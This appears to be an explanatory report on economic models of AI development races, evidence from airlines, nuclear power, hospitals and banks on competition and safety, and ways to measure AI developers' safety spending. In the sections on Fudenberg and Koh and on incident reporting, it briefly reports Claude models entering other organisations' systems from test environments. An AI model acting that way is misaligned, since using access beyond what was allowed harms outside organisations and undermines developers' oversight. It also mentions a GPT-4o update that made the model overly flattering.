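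The other is the contest for commercial leadership. Gan assumes that the winner takes a prize worth half the industry's total value (π = 0.5). Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. The full hurdle for a racing lab is *N*·*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π. With three labs, that comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

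| Case | Capability research, share of computing power | Takeoff period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

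The 69-month case requires labs to give up almost all capability research for years. A rule that delays arrival by no more than a year seems more realistic, but such a rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model.

Gan then tests what happens if every lab must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety. The probability of catastrophe in a three-lab race falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond, but they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, the most the requirement allows. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the probability to 4.1%. A developer could therefore increase its safety budget fivefold and still be racing, so its budget alone is a poor guide to how cautious it is. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

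The race in this model would also slow without a common rule if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. The labs would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. A lab that did more research would bring everyone's arrival date closer and raise the danger for everyone, and both effects would be one *N*th of what they would be if all the labs sped up together. Each lab would therefore face the same trade-off as the whole industry and slow to the coordinated pace.

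Real publication would fall well short of this. Labs would publish late or keep some research private, which would restore part of the contest, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement could use the findings. The model also covers only the danger from loss of control at the labs. It leaves out criminals who use published findings to build weapons, so the result is a weak argument for releasing everything.

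### How much depends on Gan's inputs

These figures describe an invented scenario and aren't estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption. Gan didn't observe how strongly a head start affects commercial success. He chose the value of κ that would make three labs race at exactly that 50% share, so this choice partly accounts for the contest's large role, as he acknowledges.

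Even within the scenario, the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, so neither figure alone is a fair measure of the contest's share.

With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50% research share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past it. The calibration also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5% to 10%. Those answers don't assume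 a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than the figure his model needs, but many researchers may still hold views that the calibration can't represent.

The result for more labs is more robust, though it also depends on an assumption. In the main version, adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given research share, because each lab's portion shrinks. If each new lab adds a full portion of danger instead, labs may slow down somewhat as more join, but total danger still rises with every addition up to five labs, the largest number Gan tests. His more general finding that rivalry raises each lab's hurdle doesn't depend on the 75% figure.

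### When rivals hold each other back

Labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it. Real companies watch one another and adjust, which may make restraint easier. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

A simple game shows how such conditional restraint could work. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies each choose safe or unsafe development. If both choose safe, each earns 59. If only one chooses unsafe, it earns 121.6 but risks losing everything with probability *p*, while its safe rival earns 5.4. If both choose unsafe, each earns 68, with the same risk of losing everything.

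If its rival is safe, a company does best by staying safe when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be at least 0.515. If its rival is unsafe, it does best by staying unsafe when 68 × (1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which means *p* must be at most 0.921. Both companies therefore choose unsafe development when the risk is below 0.515 and safe development when it is above 0.921. Between those values, each does best by copying the other, so safe development by both companies can last, and so can unsafe development by both.

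*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a richer model, where two firms can change how fast they develop capability at any time. A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety work can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between zero and the firms' top speed of one. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, which in this model means advancing at speed *g*.

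A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. Its size determines what they do:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they race. Both firms advance faster by 1 − *g* when they race than when they pace, and their profits grow faster by the whole expression. The danger is too small to outweigh this, so neither firm wants a joint slowdown.
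- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or pace. Both would prefer to pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race as well.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing breaks down. The danger is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps going.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so the outcome depends on expectations. If *g*, the speed of safety work, is 0.9 instead, the boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

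But pacing requires the leader to hold back until its rival catches up, after which the two advance together. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger for too long. Firms that would have paced early on may therefore refuse to do so later.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because a firm can cheat without being noticed right away. Suppose outsiders learn about a model only after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), and a rival that starts racing after discovering the cheating can't close the gap.

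With the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 times a firm's starting profit. Cheating is worth about 0.34 times that profit if the rival notices immediately and almost 0.42 times if it never does. Cheating becomes more profitable than pacing once the rival takes longer than about 0.6 of the model's time units to notice, and those units don't correspond to any particular number of months. When the danger is above the upper boundary, though, pacing can last however long the rival takes.

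Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag. Their calculation probably understates the value of this access, because they assume that a model is not dangerous until its developer deploys it. This isn't always true, since Anthropic has reported that Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments.

This conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing rivals' capabilities increases danger. The results differ because teams in a single race can use this knowledge only to decide how far to cut their own precautions, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Frontier developers release several models a year, so repeated competition describes them better, at least until one of them expects the next model to settle the race.

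### Disputed assumptions about danger and delay

Economists disagree about whether greater danger would deter racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it wouldn't. In its model, every player faces the same risk of ruin, so the risk doesn't affect their decisions about when to deploy, however large the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the leading firm's capability, and that firm can reduce its own exposure by slowing down. The disagreement is therefore partly factual. A company's caution would protect it very little if several developers could each cause the same catastrophe at about the same time, but a clear leader has more reason to be careful.

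Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long, to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. The wait is too long only when judged by the firms' joint profits. A company waiting for a rival to discover the dangers would look cautious to an outsider, even if it did no safety work of its own.

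### What changes with industrial structure

Monopoly removes the rivalry in all these models, but it doesn't make a developer care about harm to others. In Gan's formula, setting *N* to 1 leaves only the discount rate, so a single lab develops at the coordinated pace. That pace protects the lab's own future profits but doesn't account for losses to the public. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when firms can't restart once they stop, two rivals push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each is slow to notice that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster is certain.

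A state-directed monopoly could count the public's losses, which would favour more safety. It could also care more about beating a foreign rival, which would raise enmity. None of the models shows which effect would be larger, because they take a developer's aims as given.

The case for a cautious public entrant depends on how private firms would react, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down. In Gan's model, when one of three labs cuts its research to the coordinated level, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. With *N* labs, rivals respond to smaller acts of restraint by slowing down only if the commercial prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps without winning it. This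 threshold is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five. Below it, rivals speed up. The model doesn't directly test public entry, because the lab that slows down is already in the race, but it suggests that one cautious developer would have less influence in a crowded market.

Government power over private developers doesn't fit neatly into any of the models. A common rule in Gan's sense limits research at every lab, while the US government's June order to Anthropic restricted the use of finished models at one company and did not limit research. Even an approval process covering every American developer would leave them free to race internally. But such a process might reduce the commercial reward for speed if a lab that finished early still had to wait for permission to sell.

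The models also use different measures of safety effort. Armstrong and colleagues predict the level of precautions, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict how firms divide their resources. Gan predicts delay, as do Fudenberg and Koh. Their models predict almost nothing about budgets, because Gan fixes each lab's safety share and Fudenberg and Koh let safety improve at a set speed. Evidence that developers in crowded markets spend more on safety would therefore count against the first two models more than the others. The table lists each model's predictions, or the closest result where a model doesn't include a structure.

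| Model | Monopoly | Few firms | Many firms | Public entrant | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Full safety, because a lone team can't lose | High safety if enmity is low | Usually less safety, falling in proportion to 1/*n* once below the maximum | Not modelled; another team usually lowers safety unless it also reduces enmity | Precautions cost speed in a single race that one team wins |
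| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Least pressure to put speed before safety | Reaching AGI has positive expected value, and extra resources may improve safety | Firms race at negative expected value, and extra resources raise the risk | A cautious project can make private firms more careful | Firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety |
| Gan | The same pace as under a common rule | 53% risk of catastrophe with two labs, 75% with three | 81% with four or five labs | Not modelled; one restrained lab achieves about 27% of a common rule's benefit | Each lab counts only part of the shared danger, and a head start helps it win a prize |
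| Fudenberg and Koh | Not modelled; in their related paper a monopolist stops no later than two rivals | Two firms race, pace or could do either, depending on the danger | Not modelled | Not modelled; a firm that counted wider losses would pace more readily | Rivals can see and answer each other's moves, and disaster ends both firms' profits |

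## Checking the prediction in product markets and other hazardous industries

Race models mostly leave out customers, who are the main reason competition might make a company safer. If a product harms its buyers and a safer one is on sale, some of them will switch, but a monopolist's customers have no alternative. Competition should therefore raise safety effort when buyers can tell safe products from dangerous ones, when accidents cost the seller money, and when the law makes the seller pay for harm to people who never bought anything. Older industries offer decades of evidence on these conditions, and some on state ownership, which race models barely cover.

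### Reputation and liability

Customers often can't judge safety before they buy. An airline passenger sees the fare and the legroom but not the maintenance records. An airline may still lose market value after a crash, and *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviews the evidence that it does. After 62 fatal accidents on flights carrying passengers between 1962 and 1985, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day. After 34 crashes that a second study attributed to pilot error, it fell by about 2.3% over two days, a loss of about $31 million in 1990 prices. Higher insurance premiums explain a third to a half of that loss.

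Lost customers may explain some of the rest. Before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, fatal accidents had almost no effect on demand. In a sample of 13 accidents after deregulation, airlines lost 10% to 15% of a month's traffic, mostly within two months. Customers' fears may reduce demand more when they can choose another airline, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

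When a manufacturer's shares fall after an accident, investors may be reacting to the threat of regulation as well as to the damage to its reputation. When a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, its manufacturer lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. After a second DC-10 crash in 1989, one in three passengers booking in the next two weeks avoided the aircraft, but most had returned within eight weeks, and the manufacturer's shares moved with the market. Rose concluded that the evidence could not separate the effects of reputation and regulation.

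Liability matters most when the victims aren't customers, but it works only up to the amount a company has to pay, so the larger the possible disaster, the more of the damage it leaves out. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the financial protection that American law then required of nuclear plants at about $660 million. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but an operator whose liability stops at $660 million expects to pay only $66,000. Unless it also counts the loss of its own plant, it will turn down a measure costing $500,000 a year that would remove the whole risk.

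### Companies that build on a frontier model

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* applies this reasoning to AI. One provider sells access to a language model, and several companies build competing products on it. A travel agency, for example, might run a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the language model. Each company then negotiates an access fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the companies money through fines or lost reputation, so a company's cost for each unit it sells is

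*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the amount of safety data the company collects, and *n* is the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the company's product less well than the company's own data does. The parameter *b* is the penalty for too little safety training, β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty, and *a* is the cost that remains even with perfect training.

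Competing companies invest more in safety than they would if they acted together to maximise the industry's profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the company but only a transfer within the industry. But with more rivals, each company sells less and so has less reason to pay for safety training. The table shows both effects for β = 1 and moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), assuming that the companies do at least some of the training themselves.

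| Competing companies | Safety training per product, compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Safety training per product, compared with a market of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% more | The same |
| 4 | 41% more | 13% less |
| 8 | 83% more | 28% less |

Each product gets less safety training as more companies enter. The gap in the middle column widens because the level that would maximise industry profit falls faster. That level doesn't include benefits to customers. With the same values, companies invest more than would maximise profits and customers' benefits combined only if there are more than seven companies, and this combined measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

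The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety training helps every company that uses the language model, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it captures half of the gain from each deal, charges by subscription and faces a ρ of 0.5, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. The companies would gain by jointly paying for more safety training, but each negotiates alone. A frontier developer is in the provider's position when it sells access to its models, and closer to the position of the competing companies when it sells its own chatbot.

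Tsoy expects that adding more providers would let companies bargain for lower fees but leave safety investment the same, so this analysis gives no reason to think that the number of frontier developers affects it. Moving existing liability from the companies to the provider has no effect either, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability raises investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment may fall.

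The paper excludes catastrophic risk, which limits how far its findings apply to frontier developers. Its accidents are frequent enough for companies to learn how much training prevents them, and small enough for a company to survive and pay for. An attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build would be different in both respects, and most of the victims would not be customers. The analysis also assumes that additional safety training never makes a product less useful, and it doesn't include a race in which a company could lose its lead by doing the training. The findings therefore cover problems such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and they don't contradict the prediction that racing developers will neglect larger dangers.

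### Industries that governments opened to competition

Nuclear power is closer to those larger dangers. From the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that weren't. Anything that affected all reactors equally, such as better technology, drops out of the comparison.

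Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. In a shorter account of the study, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers. Her explanation is that a reactor makes large profits while it runs, so an incident that shuts it down is expensive. A utility that can charge customers for its costs loses less. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, which could have exposed them to more accidents.

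The size of the improvement is uncertain because unsafe events are rare and the estimates are noisy. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Competition does not seem to have visibly harmed safety at American reactors, but it may not have improved it much either.

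Neither side could measure the chance of a meltdown. Hausman assumes it rises and falls with the frequency of the smaller events, which is plausible but hard to check. She also stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. It might fail at a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

The evidence from English hospitals is more favourable to competition. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* describes a National Health Service (NHS) reform that gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) used a difference-in-differences design to study 162 hospitals. After the reform, patients in areas where hospitals had more scope to compete were less likely to die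 and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

Fixed prices probably helped, because a hospital that can't undercut its rivals has to attract patients with better care. AI developers can compete on price and capability as well as safety. The hospitals were also public, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. They became safer when they had to compete, though their ownership didn't change, so competition and private ownership can have separate effects.

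US airlines faced much stronger price competition after deregulation in 1978. If they had responded by cutting maintenance spending, accidents from equipment failure should have become more common. Rose reports that the rate of such accidents at established airlines fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, while their total accident rate fell by 54%. Accidents had been declining for decades, and she found no statistically significant change in the trend after deregulation.

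The safety record of new airlines is harder to interpret. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was one in 870,000 flights on new airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. But the deaths on new airlines came from only three accidents, each at a different one of the 19 airlines, and most studies that counted all accidents found new airlines no worse. Deregulation had also left the FAA's safety rules in force. When the agency tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, their passenger death rate fell by more than half.

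### Competition and thin profits

Competition may still weaken safety indirectly by reducing profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents when their margins had been 7.6 percentage points higher. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when she compared each airline with itself over time, so it probably isn't just due to some airlines having good managers who achieve both profits and safety.

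Among the smallest airlines in the sample, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents (hazardous events without serious injury or damage), but among the largest, higher margins were associated with more. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in bad years, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. If the same is true of AI, financial pressure should affect safety less at Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, than at a start-up that depends on its next funding round.

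Rose's study is about profitability, and an airline can lose money for reasons unrelated to competition. Its estimate still gives a sense of scale, implying that if fiercer competition cut an airline's margin by 7.6 points, accidents would rise by less than 8%. That is small compared with the 54% decline in accidents over the same years as deregulation.

Later research complicates the link between profit and safety. BYU reports that in a study Peter Madsen carried out there of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results were above or below its profit target. Airlines close to their targets had the highest risk, perhaps because a small saving could determine whether they met them. An AI developer just short of a revenue goal may therefore deserve more attention than one with heavy losses.

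Banking provides stronger support for the worry about competition. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) examined large American banks as deregulation exposed them to more rivals. A bank protected from competition can expect years of high profits, which it would lose if it failed, so it has a reason to be careful. Competition weakens that reason by reducing future profits. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. Deposit insurance makes the problem worse because insured depositors have no reason to leave a reckless bank.

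Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, share this worry about competition between AI developers. But they add that concentration creates its own safety risk, since a flaw in one model that the whole economy uses could cause failures everywhere at once.

The evidence from banks and reactors can be reconciled, because in both industries the prospect of future profits makes companies careful. Competition gave reactor owners more to lose from a shutdown, since they now kept the profits from running their reactors well, but it gave banks less to lose from failure. Its effect on AI developers may therefore depend less on the number of rivals than on whether a developer expects to be profitable for long enough to care about its future.

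### State ownership

A state-owned enterprise has less reason than a private company to cut safety for profit. It may also have less reason to fear the cost of an accident. If the treasury always covers its losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint, a fine or a shutdown won't threaten its survival.

Ownership also affects how easily a regulator can enforce safety rules. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on a private company, but fining a state-owned one just moves money between public budgets or falls on taxpayers. Closing a state-owned plant costs the government revenue and may leave voters without electricity or water. The plant's managers may also have allies in government who outrank the regulator, especially if one minister is responsible for both production and safety.

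American utilities fit this account. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private facilities under the same federal laws, covering air pollution from power plants and hospitals and drinking water from water utilities. The public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Because the legal duties were the same, stricter rules for private owners don't explain the difference. But the study covers routine compliance, and a public body might behave differently when a disaster would bring down the government.

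Chinese coal mines are weaker evidence against this pattern than they first appear. Tim Wright's *The Political Economy of Coal Mine Disasters in China* (2004) describes far higher death rates per tonne of coal in small township and village mines than in large state mines. But the large mines also had better equipment and more skilled workers, so ownership alone can't explain the gap. The small mines also didn't operate in a market free of state involvement, because local governments often depended on their income while being responsible for inspecting them. The same conflict of interest weakens the regulation of public utilities.

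Nuclear power allows a wider comparison, but of reliability rather than safety. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) classified reactors in 38 countries by whether their owners were mainly public or private, whether the same company also ran the grid, and whether electricity was sold in a competitive market. Liberalisation coincided with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but with modest gains or none elsewhere. If private ownership or competition alone were enough, large gains should have been more widespread.

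Comparing countries at one moment can be misleading. French nuclear reactors were once more reliable than American ones, and researchers credited France's standard designs and single national monopoly, which made it easier to pass on lessons from one plant to another. But from 2009 to 2018, reactors were available 92% of the time in the United States and 73% in France. Availability is also an imperfect guide to safety, because an operator can keep a reactor running when it should stop for repairs.

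A government can make an enterprise more accountable without selling it. Benson cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal-fired power plants into separate companies but kept ownership. Forced shutdowns fell by 25%. The comparable reform for a state-directed AI champion would be a separate budget and a safety regulator that doesn't answer to the ministry in charge of the project.

### How much of this applies to AI

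All these studies depended on counts of accidents or violations. Airline crashes are almost impossible to hide, but Rose still needed three decades of data to find an effect of a few per cent. The average airline in her sample had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. Five large American developers with a few years of public records provide too little data for a similar test.

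Counts of AI incidents also depend heavily on what developers choose to report. Anthropic itself reported the four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, and a less careful company might not have noticed or disclosed them. Rose saw the same problem in aviation, where safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. A developer that reports many incidents could therefore be safer than one that reports none.

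Aviation and nuclear power also have mature safety standards. An inspector who finds a cracked engine part knows what the rules require and can ground the aircraft. Frontier AI developers agree much less on which test results are dangerous or how to respond to them. Without a shared standard, customers can't easily compare developers' safety, and a company that spends more on safety may get no credit for it.

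Inspection is the part of the nuclear evidence that AI policy could copy most directly. Hausman's explanation depends on owners fearing a shutdown, and American developers have had reason to fear one since June, when the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline. But the government didn't explain in the order what its security concern was. A company that doesn't know why it was penalized can't avoid another penalty through better safety work, so occasional unexplained orders are a poor substitute for regular inspections under known rules.

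Frontier AI differs most from these industries in who is harmed. A crash destroys the airline's own aircraft and kills its own customers, and a hospital's mistakes hurt its own patients. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, so the developer may not lose customers or be held liable. The harm can also be harder to stop, because a developer can't recall a model whose weights other people have already copied, whereas an operator can shut down a reactor. Competition should therefore do the most to reduce faults that paying users notice, such as unreliable code or false answers, and the least to reduce dangers to everyone else. A developer could steadily improve on the faults its customers notice while neglecting other dangers, and a single overall safety grade might not reveal this.

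## Estimating what developers spend on safety

No leading developer appears to publish a breakdown of its costs, which would show how much of its safety work deals with faults that customers notice and how much with dangers to everyone else. Outsiders have to piece together estimates from budgets, staff numbers and shares of computing power, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count.

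### Budgets, staff and computing power

A budget is the most complete measure in principle, because it puts salaries, chips and outside contracts into the same unit. American accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development (R&D), but not how much of that goes to safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into R&D computing, other computing, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, it couldn't separate out even the staff costs. Safety work is spread across these categories. Interpretability researchers are staff, their experiments use R&D computing, and a filter that checks customers' requests uses other computing.

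Differences in salaries also distort comparisons of safety budgets. If private companies compete for the same few safety researchers and double their salaries, the companies' safety budgets grow without any extra work being done. A state laboratory that pays half as much could employ the same number of people and appear half as committed to safety.

Counting staff avoids that problem but requires a rule about who counts. The Future of Life Institute's survey counted only technical staff on teams that focus mainly on safety research. This rule leaves out security staff and anyone who does safety work on a product team. Three product engineers who each spend a third of their time on safety do the equivalent of one full-time job, but they add nothing to the count. The rule therefore favours companies that put safety in a separate department. Staff numbers will also become a less useful measure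 as AI systems do more of the research, since ten people directing a thousand AI agents may do more than a hundred people working without them.

Computing power may be easier to check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power, and said it would let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its own figures. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. An evaluator could compare the share a developer says it uses for safety with records of which chips ran which jobs, though someone would still have to decide which jobs were safety work.

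Measuring safety investment as a share of computing power gives more weight to work that needs many chips. Training a model to monitor another model may use a lot of them, for example, while interviewing biologists about weapons risks uses almost none. Calculating the share also requires a figure for total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the computing power that five large American developers use for R&D and for inference (running finished models). Those estimates could supply the total, but only the developers know how much of it goes to safety.

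### Costs with more than one purpose

Much of what developers call safety work also helps them commercially. Securing model weights, for example, keeps them from competitors as well as from criminals and hostile governments, so a company that cared nothing about the public would still pay for a good deal of it. Content moderation protects users and the company's reputation, but does little to prevent a model from escaping human control.

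Training costs are harder to divide between safety and product development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update because the update made the model too flattering. Fixing that fault improved the product and reduced the risk that the model would encourage a user's harmful beliefs. An accountant could count all, none, or an arbitrary fraction of this work as safety spending.

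Some developers stretch the category of safety spending further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is building an automated AI researcher partly because such a system could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That may be true, but by the same reasoning almost any spending on capabilities could count as safety spending. It would be more sensible to count only the computing power and staff time that the automated researcher uses on safety problems.

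Economists would probably prefer to count only the cost that a developer accepts beyond what its own profits justify. This measure is closest to what the race models describe, but nobody can observe what a company would have spent if it had cared only about profit.

The cost of delay is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that most of it is lost income that no budget records. On 18 August 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) specifies that the pause covered only some frontier training. The pause may have cost OpenAI little if it used the free chips to serve customers, but it could have cost a great deal if the chips sat idle while rivals caught up.

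The table shows how much these choices affect the estimate for a hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year. Each row adds one kind of work to the definition of safety.

| Work added to the definition | Cost | Running total | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by dedicated safety teams | $150 million | $150 million | 1.5% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $50 million | $200 million | 2% |
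| Monitoring and content moderation | $400 million | $600 million | 6% |
| Security | $200 million | $800 million | 8% |
| Training that makes models both safer and more useful | $600 million | $1.4 billion | 14% |

The developer could truthfully report any share from 1.5% to 14%, a ninefold range. If it also delayed a release and lost $200 million in profit, counting that loss as a cost would raise the highest share to almost 16%. The share also depends on whether it is measured against all spending or only R&D. Research and testing are 2% of all spending, but 5% of R&D if R&D costs $4 billion.

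The definition can change which developer appears to spend more on safety. Suppose a rival also spends $10 billion in total, including $300 million on dedicated safety research and $400 million on everything else in the table. It spends twice as much on safety as the first developer under the narrowest definition (3% against 1.5%) but half as much under the broadest (7% against 14%).

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

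In 2023 OpenAI made the industry's best-known spending pledge, but left the definition open. It promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company then had available. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people.

Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise and that its leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. These sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to a daily.dev summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team's actual share was 1% to 2%. The summary doesn't specify the period or what total the percentage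 is based on, so the figure is rough.

The promise was ambiguous from the start. One person told Fortune that OpenAI had not settled whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years, according to Quartz. Growth makes the difference larger still. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and three times as much each year after that, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. It could interpret a 20% promise in at least three ways:

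- 20% of whatever it has each year, which comes to 800 units;
- 20% of the first year's amount, every year, which comes to 80 units, or 2% of the total;
- 5% of the first year's amount, every year, which comes to 20 units, or 0.5% of the total.

The most generous reading implies forty times as much computing power as the least generous one. OpenAI's wording referred to the computing power then available, which fits the second and third readings better than the first. A team given 1% to 2% of a fast-growing total might therefore have received roughly what a literal reading required, although Fortune's sources didn't see it that way.

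More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. We can't infer from these departures how much safety work OpenAI did afterwards, because it could hire replacements or move the work to other teams. By 2026, OpenAI listed eight areas of technical safety research in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

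### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published the closest available figure to a current share of resources that a developer devotes to safety. On 17 September 2026, it estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its R&D computing power from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research by AI systems used about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

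EconoTimes doesn't explain what Anthropic counted as safety work, and a single week may not be typical, particularly if a large training run started or finished during it. The figure also leaves out the computing power used to serve customers. If R&D used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety work within R&D would be 3% of the company's total. That would be below the 5% Gan assumed for each lab, but including monitoring and filters for customers could raise the share.

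Anthropic's finances don't provide a way to convert this share into dollars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for its stock market listing as showing computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Taking 6% of that total would not give a sound estimate of safety spending, because the commitments are for future computing power, much of it presumably for customers, while the 6% describes one week of R&D.

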